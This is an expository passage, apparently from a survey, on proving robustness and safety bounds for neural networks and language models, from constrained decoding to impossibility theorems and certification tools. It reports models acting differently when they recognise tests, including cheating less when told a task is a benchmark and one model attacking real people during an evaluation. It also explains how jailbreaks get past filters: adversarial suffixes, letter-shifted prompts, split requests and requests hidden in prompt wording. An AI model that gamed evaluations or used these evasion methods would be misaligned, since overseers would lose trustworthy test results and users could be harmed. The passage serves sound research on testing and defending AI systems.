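where C is the volume of inputs to which the classifier gives that label. Tight packing is not enough, since two classes could be packed into the same region. If the regions for different classes are also more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier does exist. Pal and colleagues cite human vision as a sign that natural images allow one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the packing for three collections of images at several resolutions. They estimated the volume of each class as exp(−λn) and found that λ rises with resolution. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Such tight packing makes U so large that the theorem's lower bound drops below 0 and becomes uninformative. The volume estimates are rough, because the method needs more images than dimensions and the researchers had to generate up to 100 altered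 copies of each original, but the cube theorem clearly does not make errors inevitable for these images.

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested the assumption more directly by searching real datasets for a set of errors that grows as little as possible when expanded. They compared it with a network trained to resist attacks:

| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Errors | Error rate | Share of images within reach of an error |
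|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Best set found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best set found | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most about 29 of the network's 53 percentage points. It may account for less, because the limited search may have missed a better set. But nobody knows how to train a classifier whose errors fall in the set that the search found. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that such estimates are made without using the labels, so the assumed errors can include images that any sensible classifier would get right.

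Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST using Euclidean distance. A set containing 1% of the images can be 6.59 away from the average image, but the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away.

Even so, dimension seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained on the same images at different resolutions. At 128 by 128 pixels, fooling the most robust network on 90% of the seed photographs took a typical change of 0.0100 per pixel value. At 400 by 400 pixels, fooling the same design took only 0.0066. If the error rate stayed the same, the sphere formula would predict a fall by a factor of about 3 instead of 1.5. The total Euclidean distance rose from 2.2 to 4.6, so the attack became easier only in the sense that it was less visible. They leave open whether the cause is geometry or the design of the networks.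 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, says the sphere result probably does not explain real attacks by itself.

### Who chooses the inputs

Mangal and colleagues preferred a probabilistic version of robustness because most real inputs are not chosen to cause failures. Their version limits how fast the scores change between close inputs that are likely to occur:

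Pr[‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r] ≥ 1 − p, where x and x′ are random inputs from D

This is hard to test by drawing pairs, because independent inputs are rarely close in high dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 points from their inner sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Mangal and colleagues planned to use bound propagation to find regions that might violate the condition and sample only there, but they had not yet tried this on real networks. Their method also needs a known distribution. If the true distribution is unknown, they suggest using a standard one, which makes the claim easier to check but less relevant to the inputs that matter.

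Security researchers assume that a deployed system will attract attackers as soon as they can gain from its failures. They therefore treat a lack of attacks before deployment as weak evidence that none will come later, since nobody yet had a reason to attack. Katz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that attacks also work in the physical world, so they wanted proofs of robustness for networks in autonomous vehicles.

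A probability bound describes a network's risk well when nobody with a motive can influence its inputs, as when the network reads a sealed sensor inside an engine or sorts fruit on a conveyor belt. But people who benefit from the errors of a malware filter or a face-recognition gate can keep trying until they cause one, so a low failure rate for those systems describes only the service to honest users. Road vehicles need both a probability bound and a claim that covers chosen inputs, because weather and traffic produce almost everything that a car's camera sees, but anyone can put a sticker on a road sign.

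Inputs can also be chosen without malice. If an engineer uses a program to search for the bridge design that a network predicts will be strongest, the search will favor designs whose strength the network overestimates. The network's average error on ordinary designs is therefore a poor guide to its error on the design the search selects.

### Systems that recognize a test

Testing relies on a system responding to an input the same way in a test as in use. Some AI models now behave differently when they detect signs that they are being tested, so their test results are not a sample of their behavior in use.

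Suppose a system recognizes 96% of tests and never fails on those. On everything else, including all inputs in use, it fails 1% of the time. Testing would show a failure rate of 0.04%, a twenty-fifth of the rate in use. If 10,000 tests produced no failures, only about 400 of them would be informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate in use at 95% confidence would be 0.75% instead of 0.03%. A real tester does not know how many tests the system recognized and so cannot make this correction.

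The share in this example comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, Anthropic's own audit found internal signs that test awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these figures and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

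One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

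A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Testers therefore cannot assume that test results are always too favorable, or correct them by a fixed amount.

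AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but also said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. If test awareness explains the improvement, the lower attack rate may not carry over to real use. Running more tests that the models can recognize would not show which explanation is right.

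## What "for all prompts" means for a language model

Anyone can type anything into a public chatbot, so protection against chosen inputs requires a claim about every prompt. But "safe on all prompts" is ambiguous because a language model's output is usually sampled at random and nobody has a formal definition of harmful text.

### Tokens, prompts and sampled outputs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt is the text the model receives before it starts writing. The context length is the largest number of tokens the model can process at once.

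Nazeri and colleagues write the model as a function that turns a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. To produce an output, a program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It stops at an end marker or at a length limit L. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

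Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1})

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are 1,000 tokens long is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

Including all the shorter prompts raises the total by only 0.001%. The number is finite, so a claim about all these prompts is decidable in principle, as long as a program can decide which outputs are harmful. A checker would run the model on each prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful outputs. But a computer running since the Big Bang at 10¹⁸ prompts a second would have checked only about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. Without a limit on prompt length, the claim can be undecidable even in principle, as happens for networks that run repeatedly with no limit on the number of steps.

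Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, just as nearly all possible images are noise, but that is not a good reason to exclude them. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) lists some known attacks that add a specially constructed suffix to a harmful request, and such a suffix can look like nonsense.

### Three claims about every prompt

Let H be the set of harmful outputs, and let Pr[H | x] be the probability that the output for prompt x is in H. "Safe on all prompts" could mean any of the following:

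| Claim | Condition for every prompt x |
|---|---|
| Impossible harm | Pr[H \| x] = 0 |
| Limited risk | Pr[H \| x] ≤ τ |
| Harmless greedy output | g(x) is not in H |

Here g(x) is the output of greedy decoding, which deterministically takes the most likely next token at each step. This may not produce the most likely complete output. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding starts with A. If A has ten equally likely endings and B has only one, each complete output starting with A has probability 0.06, while the one starting with B has probability 0.4.

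Impossible harm implies the other two claims, because the greedy output always has a positive probability. Limited risk and a harmless greedy output do not imply each other. A greedy output of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 10⁻²³, so it could be harmful without exceeding any realistic τ. If the model instead refuses a request with probability 0.51 and otherwise gives a harmful answer, the greedy output may be a refusal even though 49% of sampled outputs are harmful.

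The limited-risk claim puts the probability inside the "for all", whereas certified accuracy puts the "for all" inside the probability. The attacker therefore chooses the entire prompt, and only the sampling of output tokens is random. Repeated tries still help the attacker, because even a small risk per try adds up.

### Why ordinary sampling makes every output possible

The model turns its scores for the tokens into probabilities with softmax, which never gives exactly 0, so every token has a positive probability after every text. Every output within the length limit is therefore possible for every prompt. If H contains even one of them, the impossible-harm claim is false, however well the developer trained the model. The probability may be absurdly small. For a harmful text of 100 tokens with probability 10⁻⁸ each, it is 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. (On a real computer, single-precision arithmetic rounds anything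 below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 0, so some extremely unlikely tokens do become impossible.)

Many systems avoid unlikely tokens by truncating the probabilities before each draw. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the two most popular methods. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability exceeds p. Under truncation, the claim that no prompt can produce a harmful output could be true, because it is false only if some prompt can lead to a harmful output through permitted tokens alone.

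The claim is still hard to check with truncation. At k = 50, a prompt has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible outputs of 100 tokens. The permitted tokens also depend on the prompt. A token ranked 5,000th in one context may rank first when the prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence containing it.

The decoding settings are therefore part of the claim. Su and colleagues hold them fixed in their theory and cite experiments in which changing the settings was enough to get harmful answers to direct requests. If users can change the settings, a proof for one setting does not protect the system.

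### Guarantees from constrained decoding

A guarantee for all prompts is easy to obtain when the forbidden outputs form a precisely defined set. Constrained decoding checks each possible next token before sampling. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains that this method sets the probability of every forbidden token to 0.

Suppose the output must never contain the string "password". Blocking the single token "password" is not enough, since the model could write "pass" and then "word". So the program tracks how many of the first letters of "password" the text ends with, from 0 to 7, and blocks any token that would complete the string. This tracker is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state with each symbol it reads.

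The empty text does not contain the string, and no permitted token can complete the string, so the finished text does not contain it either. This proof does not depend on the network's weights or the prompt, so it holds for every model and every prompt.

Other constraints require looking ahead. In an example from Nagy and colleagues, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written "1+2" so far. The program blocks "+" as the next token, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. It permits another "2", because the text could still become "1+221".

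Whether a valid ending exists is undecidable in general, even when a program can check any finished text. Nagy and colleagues show that the guarantee does not depend on this step, because their algorithm also checks the finished text and returns it only if it passes. A faulty look-ahead can waste time or leave the user with no output, but it cannot let a forbidden text through. They used the method to make models write programs without type errors in part of TypeScript.

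*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for models that refine many positions of a text together instead of writing from left to right. The guarantee covers rules that finite automata can express, but not richer ones such as context-free grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) cites studies in which constraints made models worse at certain tasks.

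These methods guarantee only what the formal rule expresses. The paper on diffusion models warns that a database query can be syntactically valid and still malicious.

### Why "harmful" is not such a set

A list of banned words misses paraphrases, translations and codes. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes replacing each letter with the next one, which turns "bomb" into "cpnc". The list would also block a history lesson. A longer list would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what should be on it. In the Quanta article, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser says that human values "seem to be a moving target". Su and colleagues point out that what counts as harmful depends on users' preferences and how a system is used.

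Nazeri and colleagues therefore define harm through an oracle, a procedure that labels any text harmful or harmless. The oracle can be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also assume that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. This assumption is reasonable for a leaked password but not for a quoted scam message followed by a warning about the scam.

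Once a classifier defines harm, a system can satisfy all three claims by replacing every flagged output with a fixed refusal that the classifier accepts. The proof covers every prompt, but only for harm as the classifier defines it. If the classifier misses a harmful text, that text still reaches the user even though the theorem holds. Ruling this out would require proving that the classifier is right about every possible text, which is another global claim about a network, and there is no formula for the right answer.

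Several outputs can also cause harm together. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2026) describes an earlier attack that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and combines the answers. Each answer might pass even a perfect check of single outputs. A requirement that rules out this attack is a hyperproperty, because checking it requires comparing several runs of the model.

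### How a prompt can bring out a rare behavior

Training can make harmful outputs very rare on ordinary prompts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, some prompt makes them common again. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture:

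P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the initial weight of the bad one. A prompt s changes the weights according to how well each component predicts it. The weight of P₋ becomes

αP₋(s) / [αP₋(s) + (1 − α)P₊(s)]

Suppose that α is one in a million and that each sentence of the prompt is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under P₋ as under P₊:

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the bad component |
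|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.015% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 99.8% |

The theorem requires two conditions. The average score of P₋ must be at most some negative number γ after every prompt. And however long the text already is, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must raise the logarithm of P₋/P₊ by more than β on average. Then some prompt of

[ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

sentences lowers the model's average score below γ + ε. For α = 10⁻⁶, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is 3.5, so four sentences are enough. Making the bad component another million times rarer adds only about three sentences.

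This refutes the limited-risk claim for many values of τ. If the average score is −0.5, for example, at least half of the model's next sentences must have a negative score. Wolf and colleagues say their prompts also work against greedy decoding and top-p sampling, because the whole model converges to P₋. For greedy decoding, this requires an extra assumption, since a component with a bad average score can still have a harmless greedy output.

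The theorem covers every model that meets its conditions, not just specially built ones. But it is narrower than the paper's summary, which refers to any behavior with a positive probability. For example, a program that ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time has such a behavior, but no prompt can make it more frequent. This program has no component that meets both of the theorem's conditions, and nobody has proved that a real model has one.

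Wolf and colleagues offer experimental support. They could not isolate the bad component of Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, so they trained a copy to behave badly and sampled prompts from the copy. About three sentences were enough to shift the original model's behavior, roughly as the theory predicted. Their estimate of β was five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to bring out with a prompt.

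The usual defenses only make the required prompt longer. If the developer puts a fixed instruction before every prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates 1,000 answers and returns the best one, the required length grows by ln(1,000)/β, or 1.4 sentences for β = 5. A limit on prompt length could work in theory, but here it would have to be only a few sentences. The theorem does not apply if α is exactly 0, which constrained decoding can achieve for a formally defined behavior.

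Other impossibility results make different assumptions:

- Su and colleagues let the attacker change the wording of a request but not its topic. They assume that safety training leaves harmful answers possible, so their theorem does not cover a model whose training really removed them.
- *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that no wrapper around a model can eliminate all failures if it is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. A filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one is not continuous.
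- *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the limits of formal proof, to argue that no set of guardrails is fully robust. With a fixed context length, however, a table of the right verdict for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts would be a perfect guardrail, although nobody could build it.

### Harmful prompts that a fast filter cannot recognize

Many companies put a filter in front of a model to block harmful prompts. The filter is usually a much smaller model, to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models no such filter works. For any source of innocent prompts that the filter has to accept, if the prompts are varied enough, there is a model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish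 from the innocent ones.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The standard puzzle asks for

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. Someone who does not know the factors starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, to get 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can first reduce the exponent modulo (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With a large n, the creator's shortcut stays fast even when t is in the billions.

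The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key, then disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as random bits. The attacker then generates a prompt with G, using these bits in place of its random draws. For instance, if "small" and "large" are equally likely as the next word, a 0 could produce "small" and a 1 "large". The result looks like any other prompt from G. M′ recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter does not have enough time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the disguised bits from random ones.

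The theorem concerns a constructed model, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 version that the model's behavior is contrived. The theorem shows that no fast filter works for every model, but a fast filter might still work for a particular one. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body without access to a model's weights needs a filter that works whatever the weights are. The headline of the Quanta article, that AI protections "will always have holes", goes further than the theorem.

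Ball and colleagues also argue that real models behave a little like M′, because they can decode messages that a small filter cannot. In tests with 1,097 known attack prompts, the filter Llama Guard 2 let 34% through. When the letters of each prompt were shifted by a fixed number of places in the alphabet, it let 88% through. ShieldGemma let through 79% of the original prompts and 92% of the shifted ones. These results show a weakness in two small filters but do not demonstrate the theorem's barrier, since a slightly better filter could undo a letter shift.

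Several defenses remain possible under the theorem. A filter with as much computing time as the model could solve the puzzle. A service that accepts only 20 fixed questions leaves no room for hidden bits. Someone with access to the weights might find the decoding mechanism.

A filter could also check the output. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even if the filter is slower than the model, but only for a kind of harm that is too hard for the filter to compute. They accept that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognize. Another defense is to reword each prompt, which might erase the hidden bits. They prove a similar limit on this defense for any type of edit that some watermark (a hidden statistical signal in a text) can survive.

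If M′ and the attacker share a secret key, the result is stronger because no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts, even one with more computing time than the model. This version assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For a single hidden prompt, it requires no unproved assumption.

### What the results of October 2026 change

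Wolf and colleagues' theorem is about probabilities and assumes nothing about computing time, so the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not affect it. Ball and colleagues' main theorem depends on the unproved assumptions that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. According to Quanta Magazine, secure cryptography is impossible without one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist.

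One-way functions could still exist despite the refutation, because they only require that no polynomial-time method can reverse them, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT takes far more than polynomial time. Cryptographers have long faced a similar situation with factoring, where the best known methods already take less than exponential time, and they respond by using larger numbers.

The refutation closes one possible route to a proof. Quantum Zeitgeist's *one way functions linked to computational limits and state generation* describes research that tried to derive one-way functions from ETH.

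Time-lock puzzles also assume that nobody can shorten the chain of t squarings or run its steps in parallel. Translating the whole chain into 3-SAT would not help, because just reading the resulting formula would take at least t steps. Factoring n through 3-SAT would be slower than using existing factoring methods. A large quantum computer could factor n and break this puzzle, but Ball and colleagues point to newer puzzles, based on the Learning With Errors problem, that may resist quantum attacks.

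## What can be bounded for language models

There are roughly 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, too many to check, but researchers can establish narrower claims. The narrowest bounds the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Wider claims cover every prompt close to a given one, or prompts drawn at random from a chosen distribution. In most of this work, "harmful" again means whatever an oracle labels as harmful.

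### One prompt

The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token. A single run of the model on an unfinished answer gives the probability of every possible next token. Suppose that there are only three tokens, A, B and X, that every answer has two tokens, and that an answer is harmful if it contains X. The model's probabilities are:

| Answer so far | Next is A | Next is B | Next is X |
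|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An answer that starts with X is harmful whatever follows, so a verifier only has to continue the other two. It keeps a running total of the probability that it has resolved:

| Model runs | Harmful | Harmless | Undecided | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | Between 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | Between 0.10 and 1 |
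| 2, continuing A | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.20 | Between 0.17 and 0.37 |
| 3, continuing B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | Exactly 0.25 |

In the second run, for example, the answer AX adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the harmful total. The bounds need no confidence level because the verifier reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues apply this method to real models in *BEAVER* (2025). Their program always continues the most probable undecided answer, and stops when no undecided answer has a probability above a chosen tolerance. They prove that no other order of exploration reaches the tolerance in fewer model runs. To save time, the program drops very unlikely tokens but counts their probability as undecided, which keeps the bounds valid.

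They tested five open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt combined a request with instructions that push the model toward a harmful answer. They called a prompt risky if the chance of a harmful answer was provably above 10%, safe if it was provably at most 10%, and open if the bounds could not settle the question. The table gives the counts for 300 prompts per task:

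| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxic text: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Answers had at most 32 tokens, and each prompt took about two minutes. Even with such short answers, 46% of the code prompts remained unresolved.

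The undecided probability shrinks slowly. For Qwen3 4B on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001 reduced the average gap between the bounds from 0.39 to 0.25 and then to 0.15. Each step took about five times as many model runs as the one before. If that trend continued, a gap of 0.01 would take roughly 80 million runs per prompt. The method is therefore much better at proving that a risk is large than that it is tiny. It does well on very short answers. When the model only had to write an email address, 15 to 26 runs brought the average gap down to 0.043 or less.

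Refusals are especially hard to certify because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a small probability. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with a version of Qwen3 30B that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled its reasoning and bounded the answer that would follow. In 301 samples on the toxicity task, the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse. They could certify the answer as safe in only one of those samples and as risky in nine.

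On toxicity, the tree search reportedly certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. But the sampling method was a weak baseline, because it added up the exact probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn and counted everything else as undecided, without using a confidence bound. The same budget of 2,500 runs is enough for 78 full answers of 32 tokens. If 13 of the 78 were harmful, a Clopper–Pearson bound would show with 95% confidence that the risk is above 10%, and 29 harmless answers in a row would show that it is below 10%. Ordinary sampling may therefore work just as well at this threshold for someone who accepts a small chance of error.

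Tree search has a clearer advantage when harmful answers are so rare that sampling never produces them. Nazeri and colleagues add up the probabilities of only the harmful answers they find, so on the small tree they would report "at least 0.17" after the second run. To find such answers quickly, they compare the model's internal activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers. The difference gives a direction associated with harm, and the search favors branches that are both probable and close to that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower bound is still valid.

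The table shows their results after generating 1,000 tokens, with sampling limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step:

| Model and request | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 0.264 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 0.052 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tools for hacking Wi-Fi | 0 to 0.092 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
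| Llama 3.2 3B, ways to rob a bank | 0 to 0.102 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each lower bound comes with actual harmful answers, which show that harm is possible under these settings. But the bound leaves the size of the risk largely unknown. For the second row, any value from four in ten million to 5% is consistent with both methods. The oracle for the first three rows was only a list of three terms, so it would also flag a warning that mentioned one of them.

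A lower bound on harm cannot show that a prompt is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues compared their method, BEAVER, with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search, giving both the same budget. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma 3 12B, BEAVER certified 47 as having a risk above 10%, and the search certified 20. However, Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer harm.

Both methods need the model's next-token probabilities, which outsiders often cannot get for commercial models. The bounds hold only for the chosen decoding settings and answer length. The probabilities also vary slightly between runs, which Wadhwa and colleagues mention as one reason why repeating a task moved up to two prompts from one category to another.

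### Prompts close to one prompt

A bound for one exact prompt no longer applies if the user changes a word. A ten-word sentence with five acceptable choices for each word has 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, versions. For small text classifiers, bound propagation can cover all these versions at once by enclosing the numbers that represent each word's alternatives.

Another method, erase-and-check, covers additions to a prompt and needs no access to the network's layers. Aounon Kumar, Soheil Feizi and others introduced it in 2023. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request and adds up to 20 tokens at the end. The system runs a safety filter on the prompt it receives and on the 20 versions made by removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last 20. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions. One of them is the original request, so if the filter flags that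 request on its own, the system blocks it with every addition of up to 20 tokens, which amounts to more than 10¹⁰⁰ prompts for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

The result has the same nested form as certified accuracy. If the filter recognizes 90% of the harmful requests in some distribution, the system blocks at least 90% of them even when an attacker picks the worst addition for each. The guarantee does not cover a longer addition, a paraphrase or a request in code.

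This protection also blocks more harmless prompts, because the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt and a mistake on any one of them blocks it. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of texts and its mistakes were independent, the system would block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, since the 21 versions are very similar. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the system has to try removing every possible combination of tokens. For a 40-token prompt, that means 10,701 checks for up to 3 inserted tokens and about 620 billion for up to 20.

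Verifiers can also work with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words or sentences. For example, each claim in the safeNLP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe covers the smallest 30-dimensional box around a sentence's variants. One of the benchmark's two networks was trained on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other on medical questions. According to *NLP Verification* (2024), such boxes are the default choice because they are the simplest shape to construct and every verifier accepts them.

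Most points in such a box correspond to no text. The smallest box around two sentences in 30 dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and only two of them are the sentences. A counterexample at another corner may therefore be one that no user could type. A tighter shape helps, but even the points on the straight line between two sentences need not match any text. Closeness in embedding space also does not guarantee a similar meaning. For example, "Take the tablets with food" and "never take the tablets with food" might have very similar embeddings.

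The chance that the box misses a new rewording depends on how many variants the designer used. Suppose the designer used 100, and a new variant comes from the same generator. In each dimension, the new value is equally likely to have any of 101 ranks, so it is the new smallest or largest with probability 2/101, or about 2%. If the 30 dimensions varied independently, the new variant would fall outside the box about 45% of the time. Without assuming independence, the probability is at most 60/(n + 1) for n variants, so about 6,000 variants are enough to keep it below 1%. This bound covers only variants from the same generator, which a person trying to get past the classifier will not use.

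For a language model, a box can surround the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) propagated such boxes through GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The boxes had a half-width of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3–7% of the change needed to replace a token with its nearest neighbor. Each box therefore contains no real text except the original prompt, so the result does not cover changing even one word.

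The bounds through several layers are also weaker than a proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error from samples, doubling the estimate for GPT-2. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases on two models and found none, but a sampled estimate of a worst case can still be too low. Their results for the first layer don't need this estimate. One of these results concerns two attention heads that an earlier study had described as both detecting repeated words. When the embeddings could change by up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target in all 60 test sentences and the other in only one. This helps explain how the model works, but it doesn't bound what the model will write.

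### Prompts drawn from a distribution

Sampling avoids the problem of defining closeness. A researcher writes down a distribution over prompts, draws some at random, and bounds the failure rate for the whole distribution. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and others have certified language models this way since 2024. Wadhwa and colleagues list applications to bias, reading comprehension, long conversations and how AI agents choose tools.

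A failure rate of 1% might mean that every prompt produces harm 1% of the time, or that 1% of prompts produce it every time. An attacker who can find the bad prompts has a far easier task in the second case. Wadhwa and colleagues distinguish the two cases by using tree search on each sampled prompt, then bounding the share of prompts on which the chance of harm exceeds 10%.

For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the email task were risky, with 95% confidence. A violation in this task meant writing any of 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. A model may sometimes guess an address from the five examples in the prompt, so a violation does not prove that it memorized the address. For insecure code, the lower bound ranged from 27% for Qwen3 30B to 46% for Llama 3.3 70B. For toxic text, it ranged from 14% for Qwen3 4B to 90% for Gemma 3 12B.

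These are only lower bounds on the risky share, because open prompts count as not risky. For Qwen3 4B on toxicity, 54 of the 300 sampled prompts were risky and 104 were open, so between 18% and 53% of the sample could be risky. The distribution's 5,000 toxicity prompts pair each of 50 requests with 100 sets of hostile instructions, so a claim about toxic requests in general would rest on only 50 requests.

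*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) bounds the risk of a language model combined with a filter. A second model, called a guardrail, checks each statement as soon as the language model writes it. If the guardrail's safety score is too low, the system deletes the statement and tries again. Kang and colleagues run the whole system on calibration prompts and use the average risk score to compute an upper bound on the system's risk. For instance, with 1,000 prompts and an average score of 0.01, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.02.

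Their main theorem, read literally, bounds the score of a single new answer, but the calculation supports only a bound on the average score. If one prompt in ten always scored 1 and the rest scored 0, the bound would approach 0.1 with enough calibration prompts. A new answer's score would still exceed that bound 10% of the time.

A more serious limitation is that the same guardrail filters the answers and measures the remaining risk. Kang and colleagues prove that their method can control this measured risk to any desired level, but the measurement leaves out any harm that the guardrail misses.

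They also state that the filtered system samples from the model's original distribution, restricted to answers that the guardrail accepts, but the algorithm as written does not do this. In the small tree, answers starting with A make up 0.63/0.75, or 84%, of the harmless probability. A program that redraws only the latest token whenever it gets an X would start 0.7/0.9, or 78%, of its answers with A. The risk bound should still hold despite this error, because the calibration answers come from the algorithm itself.

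The missing step is a bound on how often the judge, meaning the model that labels answers as harmful or harmless, is wrong. If the judge and the people who define harm look at the same distribution of prompts and answers, then

Pr[answer is harmful] ≤ Pr[judge flags the answer] + Pr[judge is wrong]

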